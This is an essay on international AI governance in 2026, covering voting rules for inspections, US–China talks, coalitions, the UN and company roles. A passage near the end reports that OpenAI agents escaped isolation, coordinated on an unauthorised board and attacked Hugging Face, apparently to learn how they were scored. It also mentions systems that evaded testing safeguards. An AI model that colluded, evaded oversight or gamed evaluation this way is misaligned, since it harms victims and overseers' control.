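Governments have to decide whether AI should also have separate bodies for fact-finding, standards and penalties. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compares the options using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A single body would carry more political weight and could stop different agreements from contradicting each other. It would also be cheaper for small countries, which can't send experts to a dozen meetings. But central bodies tend to be slow, and a badly designed one may be hard to fix. Governments also have to choose between broad membership and demanding rules. Cihon and his co-authors thought a well-designed central body could be better than scattered ones, but that getting stuck with an inadequate one could be worse.

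The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) favors several bodies over one. It argues that AI raises too many different problems for a single institution, and that governments can choose different partners for each problem and begin with voluntary agreements when a treaty cannot be agreed. Huw Roberts and three co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024). They argued that a powerful new agency is unlikely because states are rivals and existing institutions work poorly, and that governments would do better to coordinate and strengthen the weak set of bodies they already have.

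The events of 2026 support this up to a point. If all fact-finding on AI took place at the UN, the United States would probably not take part, and if it all took place in the institutes' network, China would not. Having both keeps each country involved in at least one. If Turobov is right that different bodies often converge on similar protections, the overlap is also less of a problem than it seems.

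The usual reply is that states and companies will pick whichever forum suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Carnegie's researchers concede this and add that dissatisfied countries may set up rival bodies to undermine the first ones. But forum shopping can also strengthen rules. In the 1980s, rich countries unhappy with the UN's agency for intellectual property moved the subject into trade talks, where they won stronger protection that they could enforce with trade penalties. Poorer countries, which had more influence in the UN agency, bore much of the burden. Forum shopping tends to favour those who can most easily walk away, which in AI means the United States, China and the largest companies.

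A single global agency does not by itself stop companies from choosing lax regulators. Shipping has had one global rule-maker since the 1950s, yet shipowners can still register their vessels in any country that will take them, and three registries, in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, account for more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity. In 1982, European governments agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports and detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they flew, so a ship with a lax registry still has to pass inspection to trade in Europe. Governments can similarly set conditions for AI developers that want paying customers in their markets, as the European Union already does. This works for companies that sell access to their models, but much less well for a company that publishes its model's weights and leaves the market.

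## Who would belong, and whose vote would count

An international body for AI needs some members with power over the companies that build frontier AI, or its decisions will not affect those companies. It also needs enough of the people who live with the technology to accept its decisions as fair, or their governments will ignore those decisions.

It is hard for the body to be both representative and effective, because power over AI is concentrated in so few countries. The United States and China are two of the UN's 193 member states and have a little over a fifth of the world's people. But since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If those two countries ran the body alone, they could control most of frontier AI, but nearly four fifths of humanity would have no say. If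 everyone else could outvote them, the body would represent far more people but might be unable to inspect any important data centre.

### One proposal under five voting rules

Suppose researchers suspect that a company is training a dangerous model in a data centre in Virginia, and 150 states support a proposal to send international inspectors there. The United States opposes it, and so does China, which fears that its own sites would be inspected next. The other 41 states abstain.

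In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Important questions need two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so the proposal passes with 150 votes to 2. But on a matter like this the Assembly can only recommend, so the United States could lawfully turn the inspectors away.

The Security Council can give orders if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favor and none of the five permanent members votes against. If the United States and China both voted against the inspection, it would fail even if the other 13 members backed it, and either vote alone would be enough to stop it.

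The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives more votes to members that contribute more money, which depends largely on the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and China about 6 per cent. By a rough calculation from the Fund's voting shares, 150 supporters could have between 17 and 76 per cent, depending on whether they include countries such as Japan, Germany and India. An ordinary decision needs a majority of the votes cast, so the inspection would pass unless nearly all the larger economies abstained. But the Fund's most important decisions need 85 per cent of all votes, so the United States can block them alone.

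Each member of the IAEA's 35-member Board has one vote, and none has a veto. In practice the outgoing Board picks 13 members, the countries most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide and in each region, and a conference of all member countries elects the other 22. The United States and China would almost certainly have seats on the board of an AI agency built this way, but only one vote each. If the other 33 members split in the same proportion as the rest of the world, the inspection would pass by about 26 to 2, with seven abstentions. Whether inspectors could then enter would depend on what the United States had agreed to when it joined.

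Some might prefer to weight votes by compute, since that is what the inspectors would check. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States would have 72 votes out of 100, China 10 and all other countries together 18. If the United States and China opposed the proposal, it would lose by at least 82 to 18. The United States could also outvote the rest of the world combined, even on questions that needed a two-thirds majority.

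| Voting rule | Does the inspection pass? | What happens next? |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote (General Assembly) | Yes, 150 to 2 | The United States can refuse |
| Veto (Security Council) | No | Nothing |
| Votes by economic weight (IMF) | Probably, unless it needs 85 per cent | Depends on the powers members have granted |
| Board with seats for advanced states (IAEA) | Probably, about 26 to 2 | Depends on what the United States agreed to on joining |
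| Votes by share of compute | No, by at least 82 to 18 | Nothing |

A compute-weighted vote would also be awkward to run. 何 reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026) that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but that its chips are less powerful on average. China would therefore want to count chips, while the United States would want to count operations. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total compute. China would have to admit to having those chips to vote with them. Any country could also gain votes by building more data centres, even though the body might one day need to slow their construction.

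### Rules that neither side can use alone

A body could instead require two majorities. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, does this when its members cannot reach consensus. A decision then needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of donors who gave 60 per cent of the money. For AI, a proposal might need the support of most states and of states that together have most of the compute. The Virginia inspection would still fail, but the United States could no longer write rules for everyone else by itself.

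This would suit decisions that can wait, such as adopting a common test for dangerous abilities, but not an urgent inspection, because the state under suspicion could usually block it. The treaty that bans chemical weapons makes inspections harder to block. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's 41-state Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the state demanding the inspection nor the state to be inspected can take part in that decision. Under these rules, the United States would have no vote on the Virginia inspection, and China would need 30 other council members to vote with it to stop the inspection.

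Both countries belong to the chemical weapons treaty, so they have accepted such a rule before. But no member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accuser would look foolish and invite a demand in return. US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A president who saw frontier AI as a strategic asset would probably want the same exception, and it could cover nearly every data centre worth inspecting.

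The most important decision is what a government agrees to when it joins, before any voting takes place. The voting rule affects that decision, because a country is unlikely to grant strong powers to a board on which it expects to be outvoted. Countries can accept Tuvalu having an equal vote in the UN General Assembly partly because the Assembly's votes commit them to very little.

### The countries with no seat

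In 2024 the UN advisory body that Guterres had set up looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including those of the OECD and the G7. Seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

The closest thing to an update is Guterres's statement in November 2026 that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This number measures something different from the earlier one, so the difference between them does not show that seven countries have left the list. Still, the Dialogue seems to have reached many of the governments that the other forums had missed. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety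 as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017.

Attending a meeting gives a government little influence over how a company in California tests its models. Chesterman and Hall argue that most states cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI, and that many will import rules and tools that others designed.

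Low-income countries have a strong claim to be heard because AI may harm them and they lack the means to respond. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by Global Issues. If an AI agent built in the United States broke into banks in ten poor countries on the same day, most of those countries would have no such team to call.

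They also know things that the leading countries do not. The UN Scientific Panel reported in a brief released in November 2026 that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. If a tester in San Francisco asks a model for dangerous advice in English and it refuses, the tester has learned little about how it will answer someone in Barbados. This is a practical reason, apart from fairness, to give more countries a role in testing.

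### The Bridgetown Call

Barbados and the UN put these concerns at the centre of a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Organisers had not planned to negotiate a text, and they expected the United States to send a senior diplomat and China to send experts. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

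The Call understandably contains much more about resources than about votes, because a government with no AI engineers can do little with a vote on a technical standard. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, as 谭 reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). In September, Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, had similarly warned that access to the technology would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it, though he wanted small island states to take part from the outset, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

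At the summit, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had described it beforehand as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Many governments could support such a framework because it would require little change from them, but for the same reason it would not give inspectors access to sites in Virginia.

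Mottley herself went further. When asked, she agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" that could cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados could use such a switch without winning a vote anywhere, but only if companies accepted the condition. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse to sell there and lose little revenue. Developers would find it harder to refuse if several dozen small states insisted on the same condition.

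### What could persuade them to join

The nuclear treaty offered states help with peaceful technology if they gave up the bomb and accepted inspectors. An AI agreement could offer compute and expertise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts worldwide AI capacity at the equivalent of about 17.1 million H100 chips. One per cent of that, divided equally among the 118 countries that the UN advisory body found belonged to no initiative, would give each about 1,450 chips. If a chip cost $30,000, the total would be about $5 billion, less than 1 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend on capital goods in 2026.

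With 1,450 such chips, a country could test foreign models in its own languages, adapt downloadable ones and train modest models of its own. The chips could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, half the amount at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk. The buildings, electricity and engineers would cost extra, and the engineers would probably be the hardest to find. Ten well-trained testers with remote access to someone else's chips would help a country sooner than a data centre that it could spend years waiting for.

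Sharing compute also spreads some of the danger that an inspectorate is supposed to monitor. A country that can use it to adapt a downloaded model to its own language can also remove the model's safeguards. Donors could reduce this risk by keeping the chips at home and renting out access over the internet. They could then see how much each customer used and cut off anyone who broke the rules, but the recipients would depend on their goodwill. Regional pools are a reasonable compromise if the region's governments run them and outside inspectors can check what the chips are doing.

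Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI governance, combined inducements with pressure in a 2024 proposal called "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". As Hatz summarises it, participating states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to reduce its risks, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and jointly restricting supplies of essential inputs, above all advanced chips, to states that stayed out.

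The offer could appeal to a country such as Kenya, which has no frontier developer to restrain and would gain access to technology it cannot make. But the chip-producing states would have largely settled the rules, and Kenya could hardly choose freely if refusing them might mean losing its supply of chips. Hatz reports critics' argument that such clubs risk dividing the world into countries that have the technology and countries that may use it only on conditions. Many states make the same complaint about the nuclear order.

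The complaint is fair, but an AI agreement could avoid the worst features of the nuclear one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so no other country can ever qualify. A chip agreement could set conditions that any state could meet, such as having a competent regulator and secure data centres, and could apply the same inspections to its founders. The treaty could also guarantee a fixed share of compute, so that the benefits did not depend on what members chose to give each year. Without such terms, the sharing commitment would be the easiest of O'Keefe's three commitments to neglect, because the countries that lost out would have little power to enforce it.

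Some clubs are meant to help their members win a contest. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies cooperate on AI infrastructure because they have only a short time in which to pull ahead. Such a coalition may still share chips with friendly countries, but it has a reason to choose them for their loyalty rather than for how well they regulate AI.

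### A place for the companies

Companies know things that a global body would need and could not easily find out for itself, such as how they trained a model, which tests it failed and how its behaviour changed between versions. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If governments' votes were weighted by the compute in their countries, most of that weight would therefore come from machines owned by these five companies, which could change the balance of votes by building their next data centre in another country.

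Guterres said in Bridgetown that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". The shift began before the latest models. In an essay collection that grew out of questions it asked in 2023, Chatham House observed that companies' decisions often precede and outweigh those of parliaments and regulators, so companies in effect set global standards. The September 2026 accord, which Zuckerberg drafted and his competitors signed, is an unusually direct example.

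Relying on a company's knowledge can go badly wrong even when the regulator has legal power. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing did not properly explain to the agency that it had made some flight-control software more powerful, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A new AI agency would start without the aviation agency's decades of experience and thousands of staff, so it would depend even more on what developers chose to tell it.

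Companies could be observers, who attend meetings and speak but do not vote. This keeps them out of decisions, but it also lets them stay silent about anything inconvenient. They could instead be formal advisers, as at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. There, companies can join the technical groups that draft standards, but only governments vote on treaties. The International Labour Organization goes further and gives employers a vote. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and all four vote separately. That works tolerably well when there are millions of employers and unions represent the other side. With only five or ten frontier developers, each company would be voting on its own business.

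Companies could instead be regulated parties, with a duty to hand over information and a right to correct errors or appeal. Of these roles, only this one requires a company to answer questions it would rather avoid. Regulated companies could still give advice, provided that the body keeps technical questions separate from political ones. A developer's engineers may be the best people to judge whether a test measures a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, but they should not decide how much of that ability is acceptable, because their employer profits from a higher limit.

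Even technical advice can reflect a company's interests. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up. Many governments there would agree, but Microsoft also sells the cloud services that much of this AI would run on. A body that published its advisers' submissions and hired enough engineers to check them could use such advice without taking it on trust. International bodies pay far less than frontier developers, but Britain's AI institute has recruited researchers from leading companies, so an agency with interesting work and real access might do so too.

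### Is a global body less democratic?

Many people who distrust the companies distrust a global agency just as much, and they have a good case on democratic grounds. Voters can remove a government whose AI policy they dislike, but they cannot vote out the head of an international agency, and most could not name one. Their influence would have to pass through a national election, a ministry, a diplomat and a board before it reached the official who decides what to inspect. For roughly this reason, the political scientist Robert Dahl argued in a 1999 essay that international organisations are not democratic and are unlikely to become so.

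Giving each state a vote does not fix the problem. States with only about 8 per cent of the world's population could, in theory, form a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes fewer than half of the world's countries as free, so many delegates would represent governments that no one freely elected. An American might reasonably ask why such a majority should have any authority over a company that Congress can already regulate. Governments in the Global South do not always speak for their people. At July's Dialogue, Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, which some governments there might not welcome.

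The weakness in the objection is that elected governments answer only to their own citizens. Suppose releasing a model would bring Americans $10 billion in benefits but cause $12 billion of damage in other countries, for example through cyberattacks. A government that perfectly reflected American voters' interests would allow the release. Making it more accountable to those voters would not help the people harmed abroad, because they have no vote in American elections.

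A global majority can make the same mistake in reverse. If a rule would cost Americans $12 billion and bring everyone else $10 billion, 150 states might still pass it. This is the best argument for giving the leading countries some protection, such as the double majority, and for limiting a global body to harms that cross borders. Such a body should have no say in whether a school in Ohio uses an AI tutor, but it should have one in whether a developer has tested a model that could help someone attack hospitals in several countries, because Kenyans have as much at stake in that as Ohioans.

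A national parliament that ratifies the treaty creating the body also decides how much power to hand over, and it can require regular reports, set an expiry date or keep the right to withdraw. Voters in the EU gave up some national control this way and elect a parliament that oversees the Commission, although many still find the EU's institutions remote. A global agency would have no elected parliament overseeing it, so it would need a narrow mandate, published reasons for its decisions and a court or panel that could overrule it.

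Mottley's kill switch would leave more power with national governments. Barbadian ministers, who answer to Barbadian voters, would decide when to cut off a foreign model, and no global majority could overrule them. But the switch would work only on models that run on a developer's servers, and it would not stop someone in another country from using the same model to attack a bank in Bridgetown. Barbados would still need the developer's home government to act against that kind of misuse.

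## How rival states might reach an agreement

The home governments that Barbados would have to ask for help are mostly the United States and China. The two have begun to talk to each other about AI, other countries have started to organise without them, and the UN wants a process that includes everyone. Governments may also do little until a disaster forces them to act.

### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

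The United States and China could agree on a few limits, enforce them on their own companies and leave other countries to follow. Only two governments would have to agree, and together they have legal power over most frontier developers.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on contacts between officials as an attempt to make stable relations less dependent on the two presidents.

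Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Those details matter. Suppose an agent built in Shenzhen breaks into a hospital network in Texas, and Chinese officials call to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The call helps only if the Americans can check that claim, for instance because China hands over the agent's logs, or shuts the agent down and the attack stops.

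The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1971 and agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Such an agreement also requires each side to take the other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

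Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it. The next day, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision an AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

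Bessent's wording could mean two different promises. If a human must take part in every military decision, an officer would need to approve each target that a swarm of drones picks. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, an officer could approve the operation in the morning and let software choose the targets until night. Even the weaker promise is broader than the one Xi and President Joe Biden made in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither army is likely to let the other inspect its software, so each would have to trust the other to comply. The reported terms also set no limit on what companies may train or release.

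Computer chips are a large obstacle to further agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He insisted that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the technological competition.

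Chinese officials may find the two harder to separate. A government whose rival is trying to cut off its supply of chips has good reason to hide how many chips it has, and an inspector would start by counting them. AI also shares the agenda with tariffs and a trade truce that expires in January. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a quarrel over trade could easily push AI off the agenda.

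### Do both sides have to feel vulnerable?

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that rivals could strike a serious bargain on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each could destroy the other. If the same is true of AI, a serious agreement will have to wait until both the United States and China feel vulnerable.

The early nuclear years fit the argument fairly well. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Baruch Plan failed. By 1968 both superpowers were vulnerable, and they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. But governments approved the IAEA's Statute in 1956, when the United States still had many times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. Unequal rivals can apparently create an institution if it requires little of them, as the IAEA did in its early years.

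Biological weapons are another exception. President Richard Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The treaty that followed in 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme while it was a member. So rivals can sign a ban without feeling equally vulnerable, but signing alone may not ensure that they comply.

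Vulnerability also does not guarantee restraint. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew about fourfold between 1968 and 1986, even though each side could already destroy the other. The argument by Boudreaux and colleagues is therefore better read as describing a condition for strict limits than as predicting that frightened rivals will agree on them.

A government can fear its rival or fear the technology itself, and the two fears lead to different policies. Bessent's remarks show fear of the rival. He considers Chinese models dangerous, but he thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, so he wants to stay ahead. His position is closer to the American position in 1946 than to the one in 1968. An agent that nobody controls, however, threatens both countries, whoever built it. In the two-state example, fear of such an agent turns a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust.

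The terms the two governments agreed on in 2026 mostly reflect fear of the technology. They want to hear about accidents and keep humans in charge of weapons, but neither has offered to hold back its companies. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, American officials will take such limits seriously only as China catches up. Unfortunately, that is also when the danger of a race is highest in the models by Armstrong and Roussel.

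### A coalition that starts without them

Other governments decided not to wait. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, about a plan to regulate AI, and Carney joined within ten minutes. Støre said he heard Trump saying only that beating China mattered.

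The result was the September declaration in favour of mandatory testing. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, first signed it, along with the European Commission's president (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

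The signatories ask UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model's abilities pass an agreed threshold. The institution could call such a meeting without having any power over the developer. Suppose a company in California finds that its newest model can take over the control systems of power grids. Member states could warn their grid operators and share fixes before other developers built models that could do the same. But the company or the US government would have to tell them in time, and nothing in the declaration obliges either to do so.

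Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board brings together financial regulators from the large economies, including the United States and China, and has no legal power over them. A similar body for AI could be easier for Washington to accept than an inspectorate because it would also lack legal power over its members.

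France then gathered governments and companies in Paris on 9 November, where they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The table compares the declaration with the September text.

| | September declaration | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | 20 countries at first, and the European Commission | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Testing by outsiders | Mandatory before release, with enough access to assess the risks | Independent evaluation, which developers support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
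| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Shared reporting, rapid alerts and protection for whistleblowers |
| A new international body | Explore one that sets standards and enables verification | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help |

Accounts of who signed in Paris differ. The Dutch government, itself a signatory, lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone among the signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts only six countries but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. According to the Dutch list, France, Britain and Japan signed in November after staying out of the September declaration, but the Paris text is less demanding. Only five of the first 20 countries behind the September declaration are on the Dutch list.

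The Paris text contains no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. But frontier developers signed it, which they had not done with the September declaration. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to build ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training. Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign, so American companies accepted terms that their own government had not. Google and Meta did not sign either, and the text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

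Some members are also making agreements in pairs. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the two countries signed a nonbinding letter of intent on 12 November to explore joint work on safety testing and international oversight. Norway's AI hub would work more closely with Britain's AI Security Institute, which has far more experience testing models. This work is slow, but a coalition that wants to check companies' claims will need testers in more than one or two countries.

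Britain hopes to bring the great powers into an agreement later, through the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the group, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain intends to bring international AI standards to it in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and India. Its leaders have created an institution before, setting up the Financial Stability Board in London in April 2009, about seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot pass binding rules. The United States also boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg, so it may not cooperate with Burnham's plan.

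Chesterman and Hall favour starting with willing states, as these governments have done. A small group can agree on tests and ways to report incidents, try them out, and have something that works by the time larger countries want to join. Members would also learn which rules are practical before anyone writes them into a treaty.

The campaign against landmines suggests how far such a coalition can get. Canada launched talks on a ban in October 1996, and willing states signed a treaty 14 months later without the United States, China or Russia. More than 160 countries eventually joined, and most governments outside the treaty stopped exporting the mines. But Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave in 2025, after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

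Finland, Estonia and Latvia also signed the September declaration on AI. They give up little today by accepting its demands, since none of them has a leading frontier developer. The coalition would be harder to hold together if its members had to give up something valuable, such as access to the best American model, or came to see an outsider's AI as a military threat.

### The United Nations

Unlike a coalition, which chooses its members, the UN already includes every state. The Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July was the first meeting of all UN members specifically on AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres described the spread of AI as an experiment conducted on whole societies without a plan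 or their consent. But GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty.

Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the 15 members of the Security Council about AI on 23 September. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity, and Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

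Their requests, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), were more specific than these warnings. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly found weaknesses. Amodei wanted states to be able to check one another's commitments, starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, called for a common definition of an AI incident.

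All four wanted better reporting of incidents, as do the governments behind the September and Paris declarations. The United States and China have promised each other a channel for reporting them. Rivals would probably find this the easiest rule to accept. Amodei's proposed ban on biological weapons would also be easy to accept, but the 1972 treaty already forbids states to develop them. A new ban would add little unless it included a way to check compliance.

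The AI industry is divided over how fast to develop the technology. People linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A government that dislikes the advice to slow down can easily find a company that agrees with it.

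Washington's most telling answer to these requests came over the following week, when it announced the incident channel with China and Trump then signed the voluntary accord with six American companies. The United States was willing to deal with incidents and outside audits, but it chose to work with one rival and its own developers, and gave the UN no role in either arrangement.

Guterres nevertheless raised his demands in November. In Bridgetown he asked states for an AI risk management framework within a year and suggested starting with shared safety measures, an evaluation system and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to tell one another about near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that commercial interests and rivalry between states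 were driving an uncontrolled race, and that the countries with the most capable AI had the greatest responsibility, Xinhua reports.

His deadline falls almost eleven months after he leaves office, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it. The General Assembly could adopt a framework over American objections, as it did when it appointed the Scientific Panel. But independent oversight of American and Chinese companies would need both governments' consent, which they almost certainly won't give within a year.

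China has offered another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. Guterres attended China's yearly AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and said there that all of humanity must shape the technology, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). The organisation could appeal to countries that want affordable AI and resent American conditions. But it would have the coalition's weakness in reverse, because it could not inspect American developers and many governments would doubt that it would be strict with Chinese ones.

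The rivalry between forums was already visible that summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) appeared two months before the two governments agreed on their incident channel. The United States and China may well continue to sponsor competing institutions while settling urgent matters directly with each other.

In September 2025, a group of scientists and politicians launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which proposed an earlier deadline than Guterres's. It asked governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for an international agreement by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks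 left, governments have not reached one. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions resembles a red line, but it covers only two countries and has no agreed public wording that anyone could enforce.

### After a crisis

Chatham House's researchers expect that lasting rules, if they come at all, will follow a crisis. There is some historical support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after that. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others if a nuclear accident could spread radiation across borders.

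States took much longer to agree on inspection than on a duty to warn. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear work and the Additional Protocol. Inspection requires a government to let foreigners in every year, whereas a duty to warn requires little until something goes wrong.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small crisis of this kind. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mostly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

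The incident clearly became part of the diplomacy. The September declaration begins by describing AI systems that evaded testing safeguards and got into real computer systems, although it names no company, and Delangue told the Security Council about the attack on his firm. The US–China channel and the American task force's demand for incident reports both followed within about three months. The timing suggests the break-in made governments more interested in warnings but doesn't prove it, because Washington had already begun reviewing models and restricting some releases in June.

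No government reversed its position on who should have authority over AI companies. The Trump administration still prefers voluntary promises at home and direct talks with China. Most of the countries calling for an international institution have nothing to lose from one, which was also true before the break-in. Britain and France are perhaps the most likely to have changed their minds, since they signed in November but not in September, though the two texts were different.

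A bigger incident might have more effect. Nobody died in this one, and both the developer and the victim were American companies, so the United States could treat it as a domestic matter. Delangue, whose company was the victim, still argued for more openness and more open-source tools, rather than the remedy many governments would choose, and he warned against frightening the public.

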